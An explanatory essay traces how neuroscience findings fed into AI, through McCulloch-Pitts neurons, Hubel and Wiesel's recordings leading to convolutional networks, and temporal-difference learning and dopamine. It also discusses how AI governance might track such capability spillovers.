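# Neuroscience as an input to AI capabilities, and how governance could track it

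## How a finding about brains can end up in an AI system

Neuroscience, the study of brains and nervous systems, has supplied ideas to artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1940s. Today's chatbots and image recognisers run on neural networks, which descend from a simplified mathematical model of the nerve cell published in 1943. Governments and foundations now fund some brain research partly in the hope of improving AI. A laboratory that records from the brains of mice may therefore contribute to a better AI system some years later. It is unclear whether anyone responsible for AI policy would know, either during the research or afterwards.

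The area where neuroscience and AI meet is usually called NeuroAI. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for both studying brains to improve AI and using AI to study brains. The policy question mostly concerns the first, because a discovery about brains could raise AI capability, meaning what tests show a system can do, or how cheaply it can do it.

Researchers disagree about how much neuroscience has contributed to AI. Zador and colleagues trace all the major leaps in AI to neuroscience. Gershman's *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) concludes that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), Ankit Patel,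 a neuroscientist at Baylor College of Medicine, said that building powerful AI no longer requires insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. His claim is about what engineers need now, so it could be true even if Zador and colleagues are right about the past.

### What a neural network computes

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

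y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that makes the neuron easier or harder to activate. The function f is the nonlinearity. A common choice returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −0.1, and b = 0, the sum is 0.3, and so is the output. If the second weight is −0.4 instead, the sum is −0.3, so the neuron outputs zero. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of neurons would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

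A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. Large models have billions of weights, which store nearly everything the models have learned.

Nobody sets these weights by hand. Training usually begins with random ones. The program runs an example through the network and measures how wrong the answer is with a single number, the loss L. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

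w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent. In a network with many layers, backpropagation calculates all the derivatives, working backwards from the error at the output. The program repeats the cycle over a very large number of examples.

Backpropagation complicates the claim that modern AI came from the brain. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) explains that the method needs error signals from neurons many layers away, whereas a biological synapse (the junction between two neurons) changes mainly according to activity in the two cells it joins. The paper also reports that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what the method meant for AI, so brain science contributed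 people who knew what to do with the algorithm rather than the algorithm itself.

### Where the neuron model came from

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, reduced the physiology of their day to five assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same moment, but a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. The only significant delay is at the synapse, and the wiring never changes.

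Under these assumptions, a neuron's firing behaves like a statement that is true or false, and a net of neurons can carry out "and", "or" and "not". McCulloch and Pitts proved that every net without loops has a logical formula that describes it, and that every formula of the permitted kind has a net that carries it out. As an example, they modeled an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but feels only cold if it stays there. In their net the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one step earlier, or if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier and silent two steps earlier. The "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor was active on both of the last two steps.

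McCulloch and Pitts knew that their simplification left out a lot. Real thresholds drift, and real connections change with learning. They showed that a net of unchanging neurons could reproduce the same behaviour, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". The simplification made their model more general. They observed that a net equipped with a tape and the means to read and act on it can compute exactly the same things as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. That result holds whether or not brains work this way, so engineers could use it without waiting for the biology. John von Neumann did so almost at once. His 1945 design for the digital computer cited only McCulloch and Pitts's paper, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

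The 1943 neuron had no good way to learn. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) tried to give it one, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. He complained that models built on logic required unrealistically exact wiring, while the connections in a newborn nervous system are largely random. His perceptron, which he described as a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine", had a retina of sensory points connected to association units. Each unit added its excitatory inputs, subtracted its inhibitory ones and fired if the total reached a threshold. Each also had a "value", the strength of the signal it sent to the response units, which increased when the unit was active. In one version, inactive units lost as much value as active units gained, so the total stayed constant. These changes made a stimulus that had once produced a response more likely to produce it again.

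The adjustable value is a forerunner of the modern weight, but Rosenblatt gave each unit a single value, while a modern network has a separate weight for each connection. His learning rule also differed from gradient descent. He took the idea of learning through changed connections from theorists including the psychologist Donald Hebb and the economist Friedrich Hayek. He deliberately left out the details of particular organisms, many of which were unknown.

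### From the laboratory to the product

The route from a brain measurement to something people use has five stages. In practice, work can skip stages or move through them in reverse, but the stages help show who would have to monitor the work, and when.

| Stage | Who usually does the work | What comes in | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding: a measurement of brains or behaviour | Experimental neuroscientists and psychologists | Evidence from one species, brain area and task | Whatever the instruments cannot record |
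| Abstract principle: a general account of what the circuit achieves | Theorists | Concepts from mathematics, physics or engineering | Chemistry, anatomy, differences between cells |
| Algorithm: exact steps for a computer | Machine learning researchers, in universities or companies | Equations, and a number for every quantity | Anything too vague to write down or too slow to run |
| Working system: a program that does a task | Researchers and engineers | Training data and many fixes with no biological source | Brain-like features that do not help on tests |
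| Scaled product | Companies | Computing power, money, users | Often, any mention of where the idea began |

Work on forgetting illustrates the first three stages. A network that learns task A and then trains on task B tends to lose A, because gradient descent overwrites the weights that A relied on. Hassabis and colleagues set three pieces of research on this problem next to one another. Yang and colleagues, in 2009, used a microscope technique to show that learning enlarges tiny structures on neurons, each corresponding roughly to one excitatory synapse, and that the enlargement lasts for months. A 2005 model by Fusi and colleagues treats a synapse as a switch with hidden states, some of which make it harder to flip, depending on its history. The principle common to both is that the brain protects some connections from later change. In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues published an algorithm,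 elastic weight consolidation, that does something similar in an artificial network. In simplified form, it trains on task B with an extra penalty:

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σ kᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢᴬ)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, wᵢᴬ is the value of weight i after task A, and kᵢ is larger for weights that mattered more to A. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its value after task A, and pulls harder on the important ones.

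The formula keeps very little of the biology. It leaves out the switches, the hidden states and the months-long timescale, and instead uses a number for how much each weight mattered to an earlier task, which did not come from microscopy. The dates are also out of order, since the synapse model came four years before the imaging. Hassabis and colleagues call the resemblance a parallel, which is about as strong a claim as it can support, because it does not establish that the algorithm depended on the images.

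The step from finding to principle is the most contested. Hassabis and colleagues want to keep the goal of a system and the procedure that achieves it, and are content to lose the details of the physical parts that carry the procedure out. They take this distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. Gershman doubts that anyone can read goals and procedures directly from data. He argues that researchers find only the kinds of structure they already have concepts for. Those concepts have often come from outside biology, as when information theory gave rise to models of efficient coding in the senses and statistical mechanics to models of memory. If he is right, part of the credit for a "brain-derived" principle belongs to mathematicians and physicists. Even a very complete finding still has to be turned into a principle. Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's connectome, the full set of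 connections between its roughly 140,000 neurons, but Zador and colleagues, who advocate such maps, accept that a map alone does not yield behaviour.

There is also a shortage of people who can turn neuroscience findings into AI methods. Zador and colleagues write that most neuroscientists cannot put their discoveries in a form that engineers could implement, and that most AI researchers have little exposure to neuroscience. As a result, useful findings can go unused for years. Many that do become algorithms then fail. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, describes a long history of unsuccessful attempts to build neuroscience principles into AI models, often because the biology was not well enough understood. The few ideas that succeed pass to organizations with far more money. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model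 costs hundreds of millions of dollars and uses about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, far more than the laboratory where an idea may have started could afford.

### Direct transfer, loose inspiration and convergence

"Neuroscience contributed to this system" can describe several different histories. In direct transfer, someone measured a mechanism in brains and an engineer copied it into an algorithm with its main details intact. In loose inspiration, a general idea about brains prompted engineering work whose details came from elsewhere. In convergence, engineers independently developed a method similar to one that brains use.

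Suppose a laboratory finds that when something surprises a mouse, certain cells release a chemical that makes synapses change more readily, and that the effect halves every second. In direct transfer, an engineer reads the paper and writes a training program that raises the learning rate after a large error, then halves the boost at each step. In loose inspiration, a second engineer hears about the mice at a conference, decides that networks should learn more from surprises, and uses ordinary statistics to pick out difficult examples for extra practice. This method uses nothing about the chemical or its timing. In convergence, a third engineer, who has never read any neuroscience, writes the same program as the first engineer a year before the laboratory publishes.

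These labels don't measure how much the mouse research mattered. That depends on its counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the neuroscience. Suppose a rival of the first engineer, working from mathematics alone, was six months away from the same program. Then the research brought the program forward by six months, however closely the engineer copied the finding. If nobody else would have tried the second engineer's method for five years, the research brought that method forward by at least five years, a larger effect from a looser borrowing.

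Direct transfer from neuroscience to AI seems to be uncommon. Hassabis and colleagues, who argue for more neuroscience in AI, concede that past contributions "rarely involved a simple transfer of full-fledged solutions". Zador and colleagues claim a closer link, describing perceptrons, attention mechanisms and convolutional networks (the standard design for image recognition) as specific insights from specific findings. Gershman accepts that inspiration will always be loose, because copying every detail is infeasible, but he worries that this makes the word "inspiration" nearly meaningless, since almost any algorithm resembles something in the brain if the description is vague enough.

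The counterfactual test avoids that vagueness, but nobody can rerun history, so it relies on indirect evidence, such as whether other people reached the same method independently or how long the relevant brain data existed before the method appeared. Gershman uses the second kind of evidence to examine a well-known learning algorithm. Its inventors worked out the algorithm between 1981 and 1990, while their evidence about animal learning stayed largely the same. He infers that the algorithm came mostly from progress on the engineering problem. That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because puzzles about animals may have kept the inventors working on the problem.

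Researchers can test whether a brain-like component is useful by removing it from the system and measuring how much performance drops, which is called ablation. This test can't show whether engineers needed neuroscience to think of the component.

Convergence can also change what AI developers do, although it contributes nothing to the original invention. Hassabis and colleagues argue that if a disappointing algorithm turns out to be central to how brains work, engineers have a reason to keep working on it. A neuroscience result could therefore keep money and staff on a method that a company would otherwise have dropped, and a later investigator would find no copied mechanism.

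### Why the early stages matter for governance

Many AI rules apply to models, the computation used to train them, or the companies that build them, all of which appear late in the five stages. The mouse laboratory trains no large model and sells no AI, and it publishes its results in journals that any developer can read. Such rules may well cover the eventual product, but they are much less likely to reveal that a brain research grant helped make it possible. Hassabis and colleagues also observe that AI researchers sometimes draw on neuroscience without acknowledging it, which makes the link even harder to trace.

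The gap could also affect how well the later rules work. Suppose a regulator examines every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and a new learning method halves the computation needed for a given level of performance. A model that would have needed slightly more than the threshold now needs slightly more than half of it, so it is no longer examined even though it is just as capable. Such improvements, known as algorithmic progress, can come from any field. When one comes from research funded for another purpose, such as treating memory loss, it is a capability spillover, and neither the funder nor the regulator may have been looking for it.

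Scrutinizing research earlier, at the finding stage, would fall largely on harmless work, because most findings will never matter to AI and hardly anyone can tell at that point which ones will. Jonathan Cohen, a Princeton neuroscientist, told the National Academies workshop that he expected research aiming at near-human intelligence to attract growing regulatory concern, and he asked for policies pragmatic enough not to hold it back. How far his request conflicts with monitoring depends on the size of neuroscience's counterfactual contribution to AI. Research on the visual cortex is the best-documented place to start measuring that contribution.

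## Visual cortex and convolutional networks

Convolutional networks apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. They became the standard tool for image recognition in the 2010s, half a century after the experiments on cats that shaped their early versions.

### What Hubel and Wiesel measured

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They lowered a fine tungsten electrode into the brain of an anaesthetised cat, showed it patterns of light and noted when a cell fired. Small spots of light, which readily made cells in the retina fire, got almost no response. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled that after about a month one cell fired rapidly as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it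 into the apparatus. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when that line was within a narrow range of angles.

A cell's receptive field is the region of the retina, or of the scene in front of the animal, where light can change the cell's firing. Cells in the retina have round fields. In one type, light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, and in the other type the effects are reversed. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) studied 45 cortical cells closely, for two to nine hours each. In these cells the excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side, often as a long strip with a flank on either side. One cell fired strongly when a vertical slit of light covered its excitatory strip. A horizontal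 slit had no effect, because it covered only a little of the strip and more of the inhibitory flanks.

Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, classified 303 cells as either simple (233) or complex (70). A simple cell responds to a line or edge at a particular angle and place, and a map of its excitatory and inhibitory regions is usually enough to predict what will excite it. A complex cell also requires a particular angle but tolerates changes in position. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16 degrees long.

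Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain simple and complex cells. Several cells whose round receptive fields lie in a row feed one simple cell, which therefore detects a line at that spot. Several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions then feed one complex cell, which fires if any of them does. They speculated that complex cells might feed a higher cell that recognised a whole shape wherever it appeared. The brain would then not need thousands of cells for each shape, one for every position.

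Hubel and Wiesel inferred this wiring from how cells responded and how the cortex grouped them, without tracing the connections, and they warned that their diagrams "should not be interpreted literally". In 1965 they added a third level, hypercomplex cells, which respond best to lines of limited length. Other researchers later found the same preference in cells that otherwise looked simple, and Hubel accepted that the name "hypercomplex" no longer fit. Hubel and Wiesel (1968) called the hierarchy "possibly over-simplified" in a study of monkeys, where only 25 of the 272 cells were definitely simple.

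### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the proposed hierarchy into a working program. Most machines that read printed characters in the 1970s misread characters that were slightly out of place. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) wanted to solve that problem and to learn how brains might recognise patterns. He knew the hierarchy did not hold in its original form, because some complex cells receive signals directly from the relay station below the cortex, but he used it as a description of the main flow of information.

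Fukushima's network alternates two kinds of layer. The first contains S-cells, named after simple cells, which detect features. He arranged them in planes, and all the cells in a plane detect the same feature, each at a different position. The second kind of layer contains C-cells, named after complex cells. Each C-cell takes input from a small patch of one plane of S-cells and responds strongly if at least one S-cell there does. If the feature moves a little, a different S-cell responds but the same C-cell stays active.

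The network repeats this pair of layers three times. When the network is shown a letter "A", S-cells in the first pair detect parts such as the peak at the top. S-cells in the second pair respond when several parts appear in roughly the right arrangement. Cells in each successive layer cover more of the image, until each of the 24 cells in the last layer covers all of it. Fukushima had no recordings of a full hierarchy. He extended Hubel and Wiesel's scheme upwards, encouraged by reports of cells in a higher area of the monkey brain that responded to triangles, squares or the outline of a monkey's hand.

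An S-cell's output, in simplified notation, is

output = r · φ[(1 + E)/(1 + I) − 1]

E is the weighted sum of the excitatory inputs, I is the inhibition, and r is a constant that controls how selective the cell is. φ is the common nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero. With E = 3 and I = 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the cell fires, but with E = 1 and I = 3, it equals −0.5 and the cell does not fire.

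Fukushima trained the network on digits and letters without labels. Each time he showed it a pattern, the program found the S-cell that responded most strongly among those covering the same small area, and strengthened that cell's connections from active inputs. It then made the same change to every other cell in that cell's plane. After 20 presentations of each digit from 0 to 4 on a 16-by-16 grid, a different cell in the final layer responded to each digit, wherever the digit appeared and despite some distortion. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only with careful tuning. Fukushima thought more planes would help, but his computer lacked the memory to test this.

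### Convolution, pooling and the number of weights

The S-layer and C-layer correspond to what engineers now call convolution and pooling. In convolution, a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position the program multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. For a 5 by 5 filter w on an image x, the output at row i and column j is

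y(i, j) = f(b + Σₐ Σ꜀ w(a, c) · x(i + a, j + c)), with a and c running from 0 to 4

The grid of outputs is a feature map, which records where in the image the feature occurs. Pooling then shrinks the map by replacing each small block of outputs with its average or largest value.

The effect is visible in a single row of pixels, such as 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, which has an edge in the middle. Sliding a filter with the weights −1 and 1 along the row gives 0 0 1 0 0 0, where the 1 marks the edge. Pooling then keeps the larger number in each successive pair, which gives 0 1 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the filter gives 0 0 0 1 0 0, and pooling still gives 0 1 0. If it moves one pixel further, the pooled result changes to 0 0 1. One round of pooling therefore hides small shifts but not large ones, which is why these networks need several rounds.

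Using the same filter everywhere is called weight sharing, and it greatly reduces how much the network has to learn. A 5 by 5 filter fits into a 32 by 32 image at 28 positions in each direction, so it produces a 28 by 28 map with 784 outputs. The number of weights needed for that map, leaving out the constant b, depends on how the outputs connect to the image:

| Connections | Calculation | Weights |
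|---|---|---|
| Every output sees every pixel | 1,024 × 784 | 802,816 |
| Every output sees its own 5 by 5 patch, with its own weights | 25 × 784 | 19,600 |
| Every output sees its own patch, and all use the same weights | 25 | 25 |

Local connections reduce the number about 41-fold, and sharing reduces it a further 784-fold.

### Learning the filters by backpropagation

In 1989, a team led by Yann LeCun at AT&T Bell Laboratories combined this structure with backpropagation. The group's previous system for reading postcodes used hand-chosen weights in its first few layers. The network in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser et al., 1989) learned every layer from labelled examples. The team described the design as reminiscent of the neocognitron but thought that learning from labels suited the task better than Fukushima's unsupervised method.

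The input was a 16 by 16 pixel digit in a 28 by 28 frame. Four 5 by 5 filters produced four 24 by 24 feature maps, which averaging shrank to 12 by 12. A second round of filtering and averaging produced twelve 8 by 8 maps and shrank them to 4 by 4. These fed ten output units, one per digit. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights, about a quarter as many as the group's other postcode network of the same year (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*).

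Training on 9,840 digits took about three days on a workstation. The network misread 3.4% of 2,707 new digits, and all the mistakes were on handwritten ones. Rejecting the least certain 5.7% of cases lowered the error rate to 1%. Le Cun and colleagues ran the trained network on a commercial signal-processing board connected to a video camera, and it read 10 to 12 digits a second.

### How much came from the brain

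Gershman argues that weight sharing contradicts the recordings, because receptive fields in the cortex vary in shape and size, whereas all units in a feature map have identical ones. He thinks this departure from biology made the method practical. The 1989 figures support him on practicality. Sharing cut the number of weights the network had to learn from about ten per training image to about one for every four images.

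His point about the recordings needs a qualification, because variety alone doesn't count against weight sharing. A network with many feature maps also has many kinds of detector at each position. Hubel and Wiesel described each small region of the visual field as represented many times, for one angle after another, which is roughly how a stack of feature maps works. But they also found that receptive fields tend to grow with distance from the centre of gaze, which a filter that is the same everywhere cannot reproduce. Sharing also requires hundreds of separate cells to make the same changes to their connections at the same time. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses do this, or how they could.

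Weight sharing may still owe something to neuroscience, though not to work on the visual cortex. When researchers cut the nerve fibres between the eye and the optic tectum, a visual area in the brains of fish and amphibians, the fibres grow back in an orderly pattern, even if half the tectum is missing. Fukushima cited this in 1980 as indirect support for weight sharing. According to Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight* (2021), he said it had inspired him to let one "seed cell" set the connections for the others. However, Le Cun and colleagues traced weight sharing to a 1986 chapter by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, which also presented backpropagation. If those three reached the idea independently, the research on nerve regrowth brought it forward by six years at most.

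The usual reply to Gershman is that the other two main features, local connections and a hierarchy of layers, did come from the visual cortex. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) describe the networks behind modern AI as "directly inspired" by Hubel and Wiesel. LeCun is a co-author, so the claim comes partly from someone who built these networks, although the paper is also an appeal for NeuroAI funding. In his lecture slides, LeCun makes the same connection in more detail, labeling the convolution step "simple cells" and the pooling step "complex cells".

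Local connections would probably have developed in much the same way without Hubel and Wiesel's cat experiments, even though those experiments inspired convolutional networks. LeCun and Bengio, in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, trace the idea to the perceptron, which dates from almost the same time as Hubel and Wiesel's discovery. The 1989 paper also justified local connections on engineering grounds, citing their well-known advantage in recognising shapes. But the perceptron was itself a model of a nervous system, so the idea would still have come partly from neuroscience.

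The case that neuroscience contributed is stronger for the alternating layers. Fukushima followed the cortex in detecting features first and then tolerating shifts in their position. He also named his units after the cortical cells and kept the main details of the proposed wiring. This is close to direct transfer, although he copied a hypothesized circuit rather than a measured one. LeCun's group then kept the alternating layers but replaced the learning rule. Engineers already wanted machines that could cope with shifted characters, so someone would probably have eventually tried blurring the exact positions of features. The recordings may have saved several years, but a precise figure cannot be determined from the historical record.

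### From the first recordings to AlexNet and after

| Year | Step | Years since 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | First maps of receptive fields in the cat's visual cortex | 0 |
| 1962 | Simple and complex cells, with a proposed hierarchy | 3 |
| 1965 | Hypercomplex cells | 6 |
| 1975 | Fukushima's cognitron, which learned patterns but treated a shifted pattern as a new one | 16 |
| 1980 | Neocognitron | 21 |
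| 1989 | Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 30 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 53 |
| 2020 | Vision transformer | 61 |

AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It still used convolution, pooling and backpropagation, but it learned from 1.2 million photographs on two graphics processors. Much of the 23-year delay after 1989 was therefore due to a lack of data and computing power rather than a lack of further discoveries about the cortex.

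Google researchers moved away from this design in 2020 with the vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each patch by the same weights, which amounts to a convolution whose filter moves 16 pixels at a time. Self-attention then lets every patch draw on every other patch, regardless of distance. The vision transformer did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on up to 300 million. Built-in locality seems to partly substitute for data, so it helped more in 1989 and 2012, when training sets were smaller.

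OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how their newest models process images, so the evidence about current practice comes mainly from openly published models. DINOv3, a vision transformer that Meta released in 2025, still begins by applying one shared filter to every patch. Meta also trained smaller convolutional networks to imitate it, for uses where computing power is limited. DeepSeek-OCR, a Chinese document-reading model from the same year, uses convolutional layers between two transformer stages to reduce the number of patches 16-fold. In these transformers, convolution plays a smaller role, and simple-cell and complex-cell layers no longer alternate. Weight sharing remains throughout, since a transformer applies the same weights to every patch, but it owes less to recordings from the visual cortex than the 1989 network's other features do.

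## Animal learning, dopamine and reinforcement learning

The networks that read postcodes learned from examples labelled with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries out actions and receives only a number, the reward, which indicates how well it did. A backgammon agent might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no information about which moves mattered. AI companies now use this kind of training on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

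Most of the ideas behind reinforcement learning came from behavioural psychology and control theory. Behavioural psychologists observe what animals do to study how they learn, and control theorists work out mathematically how to steer a system well over time. The common claim that reinforcement learning came from the brain merges these two fields with neuroscience, in which researchers measure what happens inside nervous systems. The best-known evidence from neuroscience, which concerns the chemical dopamine, arrived after the algorithm that explained it.

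### Learning from surprise

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, under which an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely to if discomfort does. Alan Turing applied the idea to computers in 1948, in a design for a machine that made random choices, kept them after a "pleasure" signal and cancelled them after a "pain" signal. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), traces the trial-and-error side of the field to this kind of psychology.

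Animals also learn to predict rewards that they do nothing to earn. If food always follows a light, a rat comes to expect food when the light appears. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it in 1972 by proposing that animals learn only when something surprises them:

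ΔV_A = α_A · β · (R − V_total)

V_A is how strongly the animal associates stimulus A with the outcome, and ΔV_A is the change in that strength on one trial. R is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and V_total is the combined strength of all the stimuli present. The learning rate α_A depends on the stimulus, and β depends on the outcome. Suppose R is 1 and the two rates multiply to 0.5. If the light and the sound are both new, the surprise (R − V_total) is 1, so each gains 0.5. If the light already has a strength of 1, the surprise is 0 and the sound gains nothing.

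The engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had already published nearly the same rule in 1960, as a way to adjust the weights of artificial neurons. Sutton and Barto pointed out the match in 1981. Error correction therefore did not have to come from animal research.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule also treats a whole trial as a single moment, so it can't represent the wait between a cue and a reward. It can't explain why a sound can become a signal of food when it is followed by the light but no food. On those trials R is 0 but the light's strength of 1 counts towards V_total, so the surprise is −1. The rule therefore predicts that the sound will become a signal that no food is coming.

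### Adding time

Control theory had a way to handle delay. In the mid-1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman was studying how to make a series of decisions when each one affects the next. He extended a nineteenth-century theory from mathematics and physics, and took nothing from animals. The value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from that point on. For an agent with a fixed way of behaving, values must satisfy

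V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one and r is the reward received on the way. E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, usually works backwards from the end of the problem and requires knowing the probability of every possible step.

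Temporal-difference learning does without those probabilities, because it learns from one experience at a time. After each step it calculates an error and corrects the value of the state that the agent has just left:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The error δ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The learning rate α sets how much of the error each update corrects. If the values are right, δ averages zero, as Bellman's equation requires. Rescorla and Wagner defined surprise as the reward minus the prediction. δ adds the term γV(s′), which lets the agent learn from its own later predictions as well as from rewards.

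Suppose an agent sees a cue, waits, and then receives a reward of 1, which ends the trial. Both values start at 0, α is 0.5, and γ is 1, so there is no discounting.

| Trial | Step | Error δ | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cue to wait | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | Cue: 0 |
| 1 | Wait to reward | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Wait: 0.5 |
| 2 | Cue to wait | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | Cue: 0.25 |
| 2 | Wait to reward | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Wait: 0.75 |

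The cue's value rises on the second trial, even though no reward directly follows it, because the cue leads to a state the agent has learned to value. Over more trials, the values of the cue and that state both approach 1, so the agent predicts the full reward as soon as it sees the cue.

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro combined the method with a neural network trained by backpropagation in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions. In *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, Barto (2019) recalls estimating that a single pass through them by dynamic programming would have taken over 1,000 years on the fastest computers of the day. TD-Gammon instead learned by playing more than a million games against itself, and came close to the level of the best human players.

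### What Sutton and Barto owed to animals

Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton began this work at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s, on a project to assess a hypothesis from A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force. Klopf had proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that treats excitation as reward and inhibition as punishment, and changes its synapses to get more excitation and less inhibition. This was speculation, and Klopf had no recordings that showed neurons doing it.

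One part of Klopf's hypothesis, the eligibility trace, became a standard tool. In his version, a synapse that has just helped a neuron fire stays open to change for a while, so a reward that arrives later can still strengthen it. In an algorithm, each weight has a number that rises when the weight is used and then fades. If the number halves at every step, a weight last used three steps before the reward gets an eighth of the full credit.

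Sutton and Barto say that animal learning theories and Klopf "strongly influenced" their early work on temporal-difference learning. They also write that most features of reinforcement learning algorithms were designed for purely computational reasons. These statements are compatible if the problem came from psychology and most of the solution came from computer science.

Gershman credits temporal-difference learning mostly to engineering, because its inventors' evidence about animals barely changed between their 1981 and 1990 papers. The textbook's own history supports him. The 1981 paper contained an early model of animal conditioning. Sutton then developed temporal-difference learning as a general method of prediction, in a 1984 dissertation and a 1988 paper that proved some of its mathematical properties. The 1990 paper applied the improved algorithm to psychology as a better model of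 conditioning. A 1987 experiment on rabbits did add new evidence by finding that timing affects blocking, but the 1981 model had already predicted that effect, so the experiment can't have inspired the model.

Other people had reached similar rules by different routes. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted its score for a board position toward the score of a position later in the game. Samuel did not mention animals, and apparently took the idea from a suggestion by Claude Shannon about computer chess. Ian Witten published what seems to be the first true temporal-difference rule in 1977, for an automatic controller. Sutton and Barto found Witten's paper in 1981, while finishing their own system.

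The rule would therefore have existed without research on animals, but it is harder to say whether anyone would have built a field on it. Most AI researchers had dropped trial-and-error learning in the 1960s and 1970s, and Sutton and Barto returned to it because of Klopf's hypothesis and the psychology behind it. If animal research made a large difference, it was probably by keeping people working on an unfashionable problem.

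### The dopamine recordings

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys in the 1980s and 1990s. The loss of these neurons impairs movement in Parkinson's disease, so the team expected their activity to be related to movement. In one experiment, monkeys reached into a covered box that sometimes contained food. Many of the neurons fired when a monkey first touched the food, but not when it reached into an empty box.

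The response moved as the monkeys learned. In a later task, a monkey had to press a lever when a light came on to get a drop of apple juice. At first many neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired when the light came on instead. When the team added another signal one second before the light, the response moved to that earlier signal. If a trained monkey pressed the wrong lever and got no juice, many neurons fired less than usual at about the time the juice should have come.

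*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that the temporal-difference error behaves in the same way. In the cue-and-wait example, a fully trained agent expects nothing until the cue appears without warning. Its prediction then jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 1, which corresponds to the burst of firing at the cue. When the reward arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, which matches the lack of response to expected juice. If the reward fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the drop in firing when the juice is missing. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so the model adds the error to a background rate of firing. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed the responses the paper described.

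Montague et al. (1996) had stated the hypothesis a year earlier, in a paper that journals rejected seven times, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. By 1996 the algorithm was more than a decade old and had produced a program that mastered backgammon. Barto writes that he and others developed it "in total absence of any knowledge" of how dopamine neurons behave. This is a case of convergence, and the direct benefit went to neuroscience, which gained a theory of what dopamine neurons do.

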